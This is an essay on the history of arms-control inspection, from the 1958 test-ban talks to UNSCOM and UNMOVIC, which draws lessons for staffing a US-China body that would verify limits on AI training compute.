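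The negotiators paid less attention to experts' fear of reprisal by their own governments. Jacobson and Stein describe an annex on legal immunities that the negotiators agreed in October 1960. It required a government to give its own citizens on the staff immunity for their official acts and access to foreign currency, but allowed it to withhold all other immunities. This would have prevented a government from prosecuting an expert over an unwelcome report, but not from privately urging the expert's next employer not to hire them. Jacobson and Stein cite the lawyer Wilfred Jenks, who thought that international officials might need more protection against their own state than against any other.

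### The search for a neutral administrator

The Soviet Union originally planned for the organisation to have no chief executive, but later accepted a single administrator, who would probably come from an uncommitted country. By July 1960 the parties had agreed that he would have five deputies, one from an uncommitted country and two from each side.

On 21 March 1961 Tsarapkin withdrew that agreement. He now wanted a council of three, with one member each from the Soviet side, the West and the neutral states. Every decision would have to be unanimous, so any member could have stopped an inspection. Moscow was angry at the time with Dag Hammarskjöld, the Swedish Secretary-General of the United Nations, over his handling of the war in the Congo, and wanted to replace him with a similar trio.

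Khrushchev explained his reasoning to the American columnist Walter Lippmann at Sochi on 10 April. *Hopes Fade At Geneva* (1961), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, gives Lippmann's version: "while there are neutral countries there are no neutral men".

Khrushchev was partly right, since even a Swedish administrator has opinions. An administrator can have opinions and still be useful, but he needs to have less at stake than the parties and to follow rules they can check, and it should be possible to dismiss him. In August 1961 the United States offered to let the organisation's governing commission dismiss the administrator with seven votes out of eleven. The council that the Soviet Union proposed would have had three openly partial members and a veto.

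Each side also misjudged the other. In a telegram of 21 April, the American delegation reported that the Soviet negotiators had not moved "in even the most minute particular", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. This was slightly unfair, because two weeks earlier Tsarapkin had accepted a Western proposal for the commission, with four members from each side and three uncommitted countries.

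The new demand may also have had little to do with neutrality. Jacobson and Stein note that the Soviet Union must already have been preparing a large series of tests. On 30 August the United States proposed that half of each inspection team come from the other side and half from uncommitted states, and that evening Moscow announced that it would resume testing.

### Three inspections or seven

The talks continued, and focused increasingly on how many times a year foreigners could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The West had begun by asking for about 20 inspections, and the Soviet Union had offered three. Time's *Russia* reported that Khrushchev told Western negotiators they could not "sneak spies into our bedroom". By early 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand to seven, but the Soviet offer was still three. Khrushchev believed, from conversations between the two sides' delegates,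 that the Americans would accept about three. The American delegate denied having suggested this.

Daley argues in War on the Rocks that neither three nor seven came from a technical expert, and that both were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. That is right, but a calculation would have shown what the governments were choosing between. Suppose that inspectors pick at random from the year's unidentified events, one of which is a secret test. With 20 events, three visits give a 15 per cent chance of going to the right place and seven give 35 per cent. With 100 events, the chances are 3 and 7 per cent. The difference between the Soviet and American estimates of 1958 therefore mattered more than the difference between three visits and seven. Good inspectors would improve on chance when picking a site, but their odds of finding anything there would still be lower than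 these figures, because evidence of a deep explosion is hard to find on the surface.

In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and allowed them to continue underground. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades. (The number of inspections was not the only point left open in 1963, so it would be too simple to say that four visits a year cost the world a complete ban.)

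Better measurements could have settled some of the disputes. They did settle how far sound travels, and they could have settled how many posts were needed for a given size of explosion and how many earthquakes would remain unidentified. They could not have settled how small a test mattered or who should run the organisation. The dispute over staff was partly technical. While Wadsworth argued in Geneva that only foreign operators could guarantee the instruments, an American panel was suggesting unmanned stations, and scientists in the United States were saying that they could make instruments tamperproof. Tsarapkin exploited the contradiction. If the scientists were right, better engineering would have removed much of the argument about nationality.

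The technical answers changed over time. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, although nobody ever built the 1958 network. With that network, they think, monitoring would have been about ten times better than the American requirement. The scientists of 1959 had good reason to report doubts, since they had data from very few explosions, but the negotiators were wrong to treat those doubts as permanent.

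### Scientists who designed a network

After a meeting of experts in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would never produce results and that a permanent group with a clear mandate was needed. The disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. Its members were still national experts, appointed by governments according to Husebye and Ringdal (1978). Americans took part from the first session and Soviet scientists had joined by the fourth, along with others from neutral countries and from both alliances.

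The group's task was to specify a global network of seismic stations, the links between them, and the centres that would process the data. It did not run inspections or accuse anyone, and it left governments to decide whether the system was good enough for a treaty.

*The GSE Story* (Console 2025) is a former member's history of the group. At first each station's staff read their own recordings and sent short summaries by telex, giving the time, size and frequency of each signal. The full recordings were available on request. Three worldwide tests followed. In 1984 the group exchanged mainly summaries, and in 1991 it exchanged full recordings as well. Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data from these tests. The last test, which began full operation in January 1995, was a rehearsal for a single international centre, with a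 planned network of 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations.

The Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts' *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament*, adopted in 1984 during one of the worst periods of the Cold War, had the unanimous support of the members. The group's work became the basis for the seismic part of the 1996 test ban treaty, and the treaty's other networks follow the same pattern. Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, gives it much of the credit for making seismic monitoring the most developed of the four methods. He was not impartial, but the treaty's network is good evidence for his claim.

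It helped that the scientists had long mandates, chose their own leaders and worked mostly on natural earthquakes, which nobody could be blamed for. An earthquake in Kazakhstan also shakes instruments in Norway and Canada, so if a country falsified its recordings, they would soon conflict with everyone else's. The group could therefore use stations run by its members' own governments, an arrangement Western negotiators had rejected in 1958.

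This took twenty years of work. The members also avoided the question that had caused the most damage in Geneva, which is probably a large part of why they got on so well.

### Three other arrangements

#### Allied officers in Germany

After the First World War, the victors let no German judge whether Germany had disarmed. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks and military aircraft. From 1920, an Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control checked compliance, with officers from Britain, France, Belgium, Italy and Japan. It supervised the destruction of thousands of guns and millions of rifles.

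The commission did depend on Germans for access. German liaison officers accompanied the inspectors, and John Morgan, a British officer on the commission, later described how warnings reached factories and barracks before the inspectors did. German courts could treat a citizen who exposed secret rearmament as a traitor, even though the treaty forbade the rearmament. In 1931, after the commission had gone, a court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to eighteen months in prison over an article about secret military aviation. German industry also complained that the inspectors were spying for its competitors.

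The inspectors' governments had different interests. France feared a German recovery and wanted the commission to stay, while Britain wanted normal relations and was more willing to overlook breaches. The commission left in January 1927 with a list of violations still unresolved. By then the German army was training pilots and preparing to train tank crews in the Soviet Union, where the commission had no right to go. Excluding the host's nationals had removed one source of bias, but the inspectors still worked for governments that could lose interest in inspections.

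#### Euratom and self-inspection

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has the opposite weakness. Six Western European countries founded it in 1957. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and check nuclear material in the member states. When countries were negotiating the NPT in the 1960s, Euratom's members wanted its inspections to count as proof that they were not making bombs. The Soviet Union objected that this would be self-inspection, because a group of allies that included West Germany would be certifying its own members.

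The objection was self-serving but sound. Euratom's inspectors were capable and there was little sign that they were dishonest, but they might not have reported a breach that all their governments preferred to keep quiet. As a compromise, the NPT let states make inspection agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". Euratom's members without nuclear weapons made a joint agreement, which took effect in 1977. Euratom still inspects, but the IAEA makes its own checks and reaches its own conclusions.

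This costs more because two sets of inspectors visit many of the same plants. In 1992 the two organisations agreed to share equipment and more of the work, but sharing makes the second check less independent.

#### Argentina and Brazil

The Brazilian-Argentine agency, ABACC, has only two members, as a US-Chinese body would. In the 1980s each country had an enrichment programme it had developed in secret, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and founded ABACC in Rio de Janeiro to verify that both complied.

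ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian nuclear plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. It keeps a small permanent staff and draws on a pool of several dozen specialists from each country, most of whom have regular jobs in their national nuclear institutions. Its two top posts alternate between the nationalities. The inspectors know the technology, and the language barrier is lower than most. They have no patriotic reason to hide the other country's breaches. They could learn its secrets, but the two governments evidently consider that acceptable.

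Argentina and Brazil could still collude. Both have wanted to protect their enrichment technology and have resisted the IAEA's Additional Protocol. In 2004 Brazil quarrelled with the IAEA over panels that hid its centrifuges. Nobody has shown that ABACC overlooked a breach, but the two countries could not by themselves prove to the rest of the world that it hadn't. A separate agreement gives the IAEA the right to inspect both countries and draw its own conclusions.

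ABACC also had easier politics than the test-ban organisation, because Argentina and Brazil had new civilian governments that had already decided to end their rivalry. Two countries with that intention can make cross-border inspection work. It is less clear that the inspections would survive a serious crisis, because ABACC has never faced one.

### A joint technical committee on compute

The United States and China have taken only a few steps towards anything similar. Officials held a first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) call the results modest and recommend bringing more scientists and engineers into unofficial talks, with a leading role for the American national laboratories,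 one of which employs them. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Washington research institute IAPS, proposes an official dialogue with subgroups that include technical officials and industry representatives.

The purpose of the official talks is still somewhat unclear, as it was in 1958. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, while Washington had issued no parallel statement. The September announcements went further but didn't mention verification. If one side thinks a technical committee is preparing an agreement and the other thinks it is testing whether an agreement is possible, each will accuse the other of changing the subject.

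On 24 November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what such cooperation might involve. It discusses how to turn general goals into claims that someone can check, describes three complementary approaches to verification (oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based), and looks at how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. The methods vary in maturity, and the researchers expect that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities and companies on both sides.

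The emphasis on trusted research seems right. The experience of 1959 suggests that good data from one side are not enough, and the Group of Scientific Experts shows how national scientists can produce data that both sides accept. Similar work on compute could start before there is any limit to verify. American and Chinese engineers could agree on a set of ordinary workloads, run them on Nvidia and Huawei chips, record the power use, and send the complete recordings to a laboratory in each country. If the two laboratories drew different conclusions from the same recordings, they could work out why without either side having accused the other.

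Instruments in a third country can't detect a training run the way seismometers there could detect a nuclear test, so all the evidence about a Chinese data centre's chips may come from equipment inside that data centre. Baker and colleagues warn that the designers and manufacturers of the chips, the cloud company and its customers might all work with their government against the verifier. An engineer from a private company therefore can't be assumed to be independent of the state, and she may also have commercial secrets to protect or collect. One partial remedy is to put two sensors on each cable, one built by each country, and to investigate whenever their readings differ. The host could still try to deceive both sensors, but it would have to defeat one that it hadn't designed.

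The committee should also leave political decisions, such as the compute threshold and the number of visits, to the two governments. It could calculate the chance of catching a violation for a given threshold and number of visits, and state how uncertain the result was. If the experts recommended seven visits and presented that number as a scientific finding, the other side would look for political motives, and the choice probably would be partly political.

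New findings will come more often in AI than they did in seismology, because training methods change within months. The committee needs a rule for handling them before the first one arrives. A reasonable rule would let either side submit a finding at any time, if it also handed over the underlying data and code. The other side would have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to repeat the work, and the existing rules would stay in force until the committee had met. The test-ban negotiators agreed on a review of their detection system two years after the treaty took effect. That would be much too long for a compute limit, because better training methods would have badly weakened it by then.

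If the committee later checked compliance, ABACC's cross-border rule would be the best to copy. Americans would lead the visits in China, and Chinese experts would lead the visits in the United States. The host's specialists would explain the equipment and could record an objection, but would have no vote on the measurements. If a site needed someone on duty at all hours, each side would have to post at least four or five people there. The chair could alternate between the two countries, which would avoid a long search for a neutral candidate acceptable to both governments.

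Reports should separate measurements from interpretation. Both sides would sign the chip counts, the meter readings and the record of which training segments were repeated. Each could then attach its own interpretation. This fits the draft by Scher and colleagues, in which each country would run its own verification effort as well as the joint one. This separation also gives the experts some protection. A Chinese engineer may be able to sign a meter reading that embarrasses Beijing, even if she could never sign a statement that Beijing had cheated.

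Two countries alone could still agree to overlook each other's breaches. They might both decide that a training run slightly over the limit was worth more than keeping the limit, and the rest of the world would see only satisfactory reports. Euratom and ABACC dealt with this by letting the IAEA check their work. No equivalent of the IAEA exists for compute, but engineers from a few other countries could receive the signed measurements and repeat some of the visits. Washington and Beijing would probably resist this more than they resisted each other's inspectors, because an outsider could report a breach that both preferred to ignore.

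## Recruiting and assigning international inspectors

Engineers from third countries could repeat an American or Chinese inspection only if some organisation recruited them, paid them and got them into the country. Each step gives somebody a chance to influence the result. A government can nominate only loyal applicants or refuse entry to the most capable inspector, and a company can hint to inspectors that it will soon have jobs to offer.

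International organisations generally require their staff to be independent of governments. Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, UN staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any government", and member states promise not to try to influence them. Both superpowers broke that promise during the Cold War. In 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of Americans on the UN staff, and the FBI questioned some of them inside UN headquarters. The Soviet Union mostly lent officials for a few years at a time and made them hand over part of their UN pay. The duty is still worth writing down because it gives an honest official grounds to refuse an order, but it is weak protection for someone whose salary or next job depends on a government.

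### Experts on loan

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up in 1991 to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, borrowed almost all its experts from governments. In an interview archived in the UN's digital library, UNSCOM's spokesman said that governments supplied and paid all the professional staff, while the UN paid only the accountants, travel clerks and secretaries. France also sent protective suits, Britain sent computers and Germany sent helicopters.

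UNSCOM borrowed inspectors from individual countries and had the first ones in Iraq within two months, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a history by UNMOVIC, the commission that later replaced it. In the early years many countries sent their best people. Later they sent less experienced ones, and the same inspector was not always available for a second visit, so newcomers spent much of their time learning about the site and the Iraqis who ran it. Chief inspectors had three days of training in Bahrain, while the others learned on the job.

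They still achieved a great deal. The Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim chaired a panel that reviewed the work for the Security Council. As Amorim (1999) reported in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported. It had also supervised or confirmed the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, over 600 tonnes of chemical agent and some 4,000 tonnes of ingredients. (A UN list of UNSCOM's achievements gives only 38,537 munitions, probably because it counts only destruction that UNSCOM supervised.)

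Iraq hid its biological weapons programme until 1995. UNSCOM's specialists found trade records for about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. These were ordinary commercial records, but it took someone who knew how much growth medium hospitals need to notice that this was far more than Iraq's could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin, and in August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted putting them into weapons. In 1996 UNSCOM destroyed the main factory, Al Hakam, which Iraq had presented as an animal feed plant.

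### Technicians with two employers

UNSCOM's cameras and other monitors eventually covered more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996 UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in *The Washington Post* that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in them. The antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which were useful to American military planners but of no interest to UNSCOM. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman about the operation, but not its Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekéus, or his Australian successor, Richard Butler.

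The sources were anonymous, and Ekéus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians constantly took the relay stations apart. But the CIA, the Pentagon and the White House all declined to repeat their earlier blanket denials, so the report is probably broadly right. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, went further and claimed that nine CIA officials were on a team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996. CBS News noted that he did not offer proof of all his allegations.

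UNSCOM's conduct had made such stories easier to believe. Its leaders knew of a separate operation that used commercial scanners to listen to the Iraqis who were hiding weapons from inspectors. Unlike the hidden antennas, this operation served UNSCOM's mandate, but an Iraqi officer who discovered foreigners listening to his radio couldn't tell which of the two he had found.

Spying was only part of the reason UNSCOM ended. Iraq had obstructed inspections from the start, expelled the American inspectors in late 1997 and ended cooperation the following autumn. The remaining inspectors left on 16 December 1998, just before four days of American and British air strikes, and IPS's *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999) reported that Iraq then refused to have them back. The detailed press reports of espionage came out only in January and March 1999. In the Arms Control Association's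 *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, Trevor Findlay describes the allegations as an excuse that Iraq exploited. That seems right for 1998, but in 1999 the reports made it much harder to argue for sending the same organisation back.

### UN employees instead

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, a Swede who had run the IAEA. Amorim's panel had advised hiring UN employees wherever possible. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* links this advice to the reports of spying.

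Under the organisational plan that the UN (2000) circulated in April, most staff would be UN employees bound by Article 100 of the UN Charter. UNMOVIC could take experts at a government's expense only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. Governments would give intelligence to UNMOVIC through a single office, and UNMOVIC would give none back. UNMOVIC's money came from a small share of Iraq's oil exports, according to its *Basic facts*, so Blix didn't have to ask interested governments for donations, unlike UNSCOM's chairman, who had done so for years.

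These rules dealt with most of what had gone wrong, but UNMOVIC still borrowed a few specialists, including communications personnel. If Gellman's report is accurate, American intelligence had got into UNSCOM through that kind of job. Who installed the equipment had mattered more than the inspectors' contracts, so a body that monitors data centres with sensors should apply its strictest employment rules to its technicians.

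The change also reduced the inspectorate's expertise. By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and those who remained had to apply for the new posts in open competition. UNMOVIC had perhaps a third of the experienced people. The new contracts only partly explain the loss, because there had been no inspections in Iraq for sixteen months and many of the experts would have gone home anyway.

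Chemical process engineers, missile engineers and fermenter experts were hard to find whatever contract was offered, and very few countries had people who had made biological or chemical weapons in bulk. UNMOVIC also never had enough interpreters who understood the technology and the local jargon. When inspections resumed, its field teams and analysts competed for the same small group of veterans.

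UNMOVIC partly made up for this by using the delay before Iraq admitted inspectors in November 2002 to give each recruit several weeks of training, including in Iraqi culture. It also built a roster of outside specialists who kept their regular jobs and worked on short UN contracts when called up. UN News' *Iraq* put the final roster at 350 people from more than 50 countries.

UNMOVIC thought its mixed teams made it impossible for Iraq to accuse all of them of hidden agendas. That is plausible, but UNMOVIC was judging its own work, and the American and British forces then gathering near the border gave Iraq a stronger reason to cooperate than any staffing rule. Better evidence is that UNMOVIC's findings held up after the invasion, when its critics had every chance to disprove them.

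Governments still had some input under Blix's arrangement. Sixteen outside commissioners advised him, and a UN press briefing (2000) named an American, a Russian, a Chinese and a French national among them. They served as individuals, but some voiced their governments' concerns. UNMOVIC found this useful, because the permanent members of the Security Council could comment on the inspections without having their own people carry them out. A compute agreement could set up a similar panel cheaply.

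### The right to refuse an inspector

Most states have more say over inspectors than Iraq had. Before the IAEA can send an inspector to a country, it must propose that person to the state, which can accept or refuse. This procedure is called designation. The rules for it differ mainly in what happens if the state doesn't respond and in how late the state can change its decision.

| Arrangement | How a state can refuse an inspector | Nationalities that the text excludes |
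|---|---|---|
| IAEA, standard agreement | It has to accept each person, and can object later at any time | None |
| IAEA, Additional Protocol | Silence for three months counts as acceptance | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Silence for 30 days counts as acceptance. It can object later, but not to a team already announced | In a challenge inspection, nationals of the accuser and the accused |
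| Test ban treaty of 1996 (not in force) | Much as in the Chemical Weapons Convention | In any on-site inspection, nationals of the accuser and the accused |
| UNSCOM and UNMOVIC in Iraq | No right to refuse | None |

States have decent reasons to want the right to refuse inspectors. An inspector may have worked for a hostile intelligence service or leaked something on an earlier visit. The IAEA's standard agreement also guards against abuse of this right by letting the agency take repeated refusals that impede inspections to its Board of Governors.

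Iran has shown how little that safeguard achieves. In January 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions, Iran barred 38 inspectors. The IAEA said it still had enough inspectors. In September 2023, after Western governments criticised Iran at a board meeting, it withdrew its acceptance of a much smaller group, reportedly eight people from France and Germany. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, protested that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of his most experienced inspectors for the country, including experts on uranium enrichment, but he conceded that the standard agreement allowed this. A year later Iran offered only to consider accepting four more inspectors.

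Removing eight people did more harm than removing 38 because the eight took more expertise with them. The problem would be worse for AI. Suppose a verification body has 200 inspectors, of whom 12 have run a large training cluster. A government could refuse those 12, accept the other 94 per cent of the staff, and claim to be cooperating very well, while ensuring that nobody on any team could tell a real hardware fault from an invented one.

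An agreement on compute should therefore limit how many inspectors a state can refuse in each speciality. The limit might be one in ten. If a state refused someone it had previously accepted, the acceptance would stand until the body found a replacement with similar experience. A state could still object to a particular person for cause by presenting some evidence to a small panel. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule against objecting to a team already on its way is also worth copying.

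### Keeping out the parties' nationals

The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of the accusing state and the accused state from the team in a challenge inspection. The accusing state can send an observer instead, if the accused state agrees. The rule hardly limits the OPCW's choice of inspectors, because many of its 193 member states have competent chemists.

The UN went further in 2013, when it set up a mission to investigate whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria. Russia backed the Syrian government, while the United States, Britain and France wanted it out of power. The Local (2013) reported that Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had told the five permanent members of the Security Council that they could not take part, and that diplomats said Russia was annoyed. Five months later, however, the Russian news agency TASS reported that the team arriving in Damascus included representatives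 of all five. Ban may have changed his mind, or TASS may have been wrong. The original decision still shows that he thought a credible team would exclude the permanent members.

Ban could make that choice because trained people were available elsewhere. Years earlier the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, had warned that the UN would have to rely for such investigations on inspectors lent by member states, thrown together in a hurry, and that clumsiness and suspicions of bias would follow. By 2013 the OPCW had a standing staff, and nine of its experts went to Syria. The UN's *Secretary-General Appoints Head of Fact-finding Mission on Alleged Chemical-weapons Use in Syria* describes the leader, Åke Sellström, as a former chief inspector for UNSCOM who had also advised UNMOVIC. He was, like Ekéus and Blix, a Swede. (Sweden has since joined NATO, so the next mission may have to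 look elsewhere.)

AI has no such reserve of qualified inspectors. If the United States or China accused the other of a violation, the convention's rule would exclude both countries' nationals from the inspection team. Inspectors would have to come from Britain, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and a handful of other countries, where far fewer people have worked on the largest training runs.

Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty in the AI industry. A British engineer at Google DeepMind's London headquarters would count as a third-country national under the convention's rule, even though her employer is American and competes with the Chinese company she would inspect. A compute agreement would need to exclude people by employer as well as by nationality, which would shrink the pool further.

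Routine visits are different because they involve no accusation. Neither the convention nor the IAEA's standard agreement excludes any nationality from them. A compute inspectorate could reasonably employ Americans and Chinese for routine work under ABACC's cross-border rule and keep the stricter rule for disputes. Third-country recruits would then also work for some years alongside people who know the hardware before having to manage a disputed visit alone.

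### Who would want the job

In 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, considered how to keep atomic energy from being used for bombs. Its technical advisers, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, rejected a system that relied on inspection, partly because they thought suitable inspectors would be hard to recruit. Inspectors would need to know as much as the people they were watching, but the advisers thought that a job consisting only of policing and prohibiting would not attract able scientists. It might instead attract the sort of man who had joined the squads that hunted for illegal alcohol during Prohibition. The advisers therefore proposed an international authority that would own the dangerous plants and do its own research.

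The United States proposed a modified version to the UN that June, but the Soviet Union rejected it and governments never built it. The warning was too pessimistic in one respect, since the IAEA and the OPCW have both recruited competent inspectors for decades, and UNSCOM had some of the best weapons experts in the world. But UNSCOM's work was urgent and unusual, and most of its people had jobs to return to. The advisers were probably closer to the truth about permanent, routine inspection, which is what a compute limit would mostly require.

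Verifying limits on AI training compute would also require many inspectors. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to AI chips at first. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock at each of the 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts would take roughly 1,700 to 6,600 people, assuming five people per post to allow for holidays and illness. The real number might be much lower, because many of those data centres hold few AI chips and sensors could replace some of the staff. By comparison, the IAEA has fewer than 300 inspectors for the whole world.

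Pay is the obvious difficulty in recruiting inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the earnings of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and those of senior engineers who develop the most advanced AI at $500,000 to $3 million, or about 4 to 37 times as much. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because most governments don't tax international salaries and most of the work doesn't need senior AI engineers. Data centre technicians and electrical engineers, who earn much less, can count chips, check seals and read power meters.

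For the jobs that do need them, the body could pay more. Two hundred inspectors at 500,000 dollars each would cost 100 million dollars a year, about as much as the OPCW's entire budget. But 100,000 H100s cost about 3 billion dollars at 2025 prices, so a year's salaries for the whole team would come to around 3 per cent of the price of the chips at one large site. Governments that are serious about the limit could probably agree to pay that.

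Good pay won't keep engineers if their skills decay, and someone who leaves an AI company to read other people's logs will know less about current methods every year. Acheson's advisers would have given inspectors research to do, and a modest form of this seems sensible. Inspectors could spend perhaps a third of their time building verification tools and trying to break them, which would keep them in practice without involving them in the race to build better models. It would also help fill a gap in the technical work, since so few people are now paid to try to break these tools.

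### How long they should stay

The OPCW limits most of its staff to seven years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that this already drives experienced people out, and that an AI organisation should learn from it. If recruitment is steady and everyone serves the full term, a seventh of the staff leaves each year, and the average inspector has three and a half years' experience. UNMOVIC likewise concluded that knowledge of the inspected country takes years to build and that UNSCOM had needed a larger permanent core.

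But a limit on tenure has advantages. An inspector who can't stay indefinitely has less reason to please whoever renews contracts, and hosts have less time to cultivate her. Limits also help keep inspectors' knowledge current in AI, where capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. An engineer who served seven years would miss between three and fourteen rounds of change.

Knowledge of AI training methods goes out of date faster than knowledge of a particular country, which suggests different contracts for the two kinds of expert. Engineers who understand current training methods could serve for three years or so. Analysts who know a country's companies, buildings and usual explanations could stay for ten years or more, and would not be nationals of that country. A roster like UNMOVIC's could keep former engineers available for short assignments, as long as the body knew who employed them between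 assignments.

### Ties to the companies

People who understand AI companies well enough to inspect them have usually worked for one, and may own its shares or hope to return. Chemical inspectors have similar ties to industry, but they come from thousands of firms. Only perhaps a dozen firms conduct the largest AI training runs, so it is harder to assign inspectors to companies where they have no ties.

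An inspector who used to work for an AI developer may be lenient when inspecting that company, because she likes the people and owns the stock. At its competitors she may be strict enough, but she could pass on what she learns. Barring her from both would leave her almost nowhere to work, since the leading developers all compete with one another. It is more practical to bar her from her former employer for some years, and to let her visit its competitors only alongside a colleague with no stake in the industry and under the same restrictions on notes and devices as everyone else.

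Inspectors should not own shares in the companies they inspect, or in those companies' suppliers and direct competitors. This rule is simple in principle but harder to apply to people from AI companies, which pay much of their staff's wages in stock that vests over several years. An engineer who leaves early may have to give up millions of dollars. The verification body could compensate her, delay her appointment until her last shares have vested and she has sold them, or look for people who have already left. None of these options is entirely satisfactory, and compensation might look like a bonus for having worked at an AI company.

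The hope of a later job is harder to control. An inspector who earns 130,000 dollars and expects a million-dollar offer from an inspected company has a reason to please that company long before anyone makes the offer or says anything improper. The usual remedy is a waiting period before inspectors can work for such companies. If 200 inspectors served for seven years each, about 29 would leave annually, and paying each of them 300,000 dollars to wait a year would cost under 9 million dollars a year. Because the field moves so fast, most stolen technical secrets would also lose value during that time. But a waiting period would not stop China's government from choosing a Chinese inspector's next employer, or an American inspector from joining an intelligence agency.

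Borrowing staff from the companies would be worse. Secondment, in which experts are on loan but stay on their employer's staff, would bring in current skills at little cost, as it did for UNSCOM. But the inspectors' employers could then end their careers over an unwelcome report. A company may lend an expert to teach a course or repair an instrument under supervision, but it shouldn't lend one to judge its competitors, and especially not to judge the company itself.

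One possible source of recruits is the outside evaluators whom Dario Amodei has proposed to place inside AI laboratories. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that these evaluators would have the same access as employees while a model was in development. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but current Chinese rules give no independent outsider a continuing role inside a laboratory. If American companies adopt the idea and Chinese ones don't, within a few years there could be a useful group of people who have seen large training runs from the inside without having built them. Nearly all of them would be on the American side, however, and Beijing might refuse to accept any of them as inspectors. A joint programme that also trained evaluators from China and third countries would be better, even if the companies limited what the trainees could see.

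### Ten people for one data centre

The earlier example of a declared training run left one day of computing unexplained. Suppose the data centre is in China, the United States has asked for a special inspection, and the verification body sends ten people for a week. They need a leader, three technicians to check chips and cabling, a power specialist, someone to test the integrity of the logs, and an interviewer who speaks Chinese. The other three are engineers who have run large clusters and can judge the company's account of its hardware faults. Depending on the rule, the body may find fewer than three such engineers to send, or more than three, some of whom would also do one of the other jobs.

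Say that each of these engineers has a 40 per cent chance of recognising a false explanation. With k of them working independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.6^k

The same people are also the most able to understand the company's secrets and carry them away. To compare four staffing rules, we guess that 20 per cent of experts on loan from a government or a company would carry secrets away, as would 5 per cent of the body's own employees and 10 per cent of outside experts on short contracts who see only the disputed records and take no notes home.

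Suppose governments lend the experts, with the United States supplying most of the team, as it did for UNSCOM, and six members have run large computing clusters. They would be very likely to see through a false explanation, and nearly as likely to take confidential information home. The US government would believe whatever they reported, but the Chinese government would dismiss an unfavourable report as the product of espionage, perhaps with reason.

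When the body sends its own employees, it picks ten without regard to nationality, except that no Chinese inspector goes to China. Four of the ten have run large clusters, so the team has an 87 per cent chance of spotting a false explanation. China then uses its right to refuse two of those four, both American, and the chance falls to 64 per cent.

The body chooses inspectors only from third countries, following the rule for challenge inspections of chemical weapons, and finds one suitable engineer, a Korean. Neither government can easily call the team partisan. But if the team reports that it found nothing wrong, Washington may conclude that the inspectors didn't know what to look for.

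In a mixed team, eight employees from third countries, including the Korean engineer, take all the measurements and lead the visit. Two American engineers on short contracts join them to read the disputed repair records in a closed room. China chooses the two from a list of six, so it has some say but can't refuse them all.

| Rule | Engineers who have run large clusters | Chance of spotting a false explanation | Chance that a secret leaks | Who would doubt the result |
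|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lent experts | 6 | 95% | 74% | China |
| Own employees, after refusals | 2 | 64% | 10% | Possibly the United States |
| Third countries only | 1 | 40% | 5% | The United States, if the team finds nothing |
| Mixed team | 3 | 78% | 23% | Probably neither, if both respect the leader |

The first engineer adds 40 percentage points to the chance of catching a lie, and the sixth adds only 3. But the sixth expert on loan still adds nearly 7 points to the chance of a leak, so a team should have a few people with this experience but gains little from having many. This calculation also overstates the value of large groups of similar people, because six engineers from the same company would tend to accept the same wrong explanation. Three who had worked in different places might do almost as well as the six.

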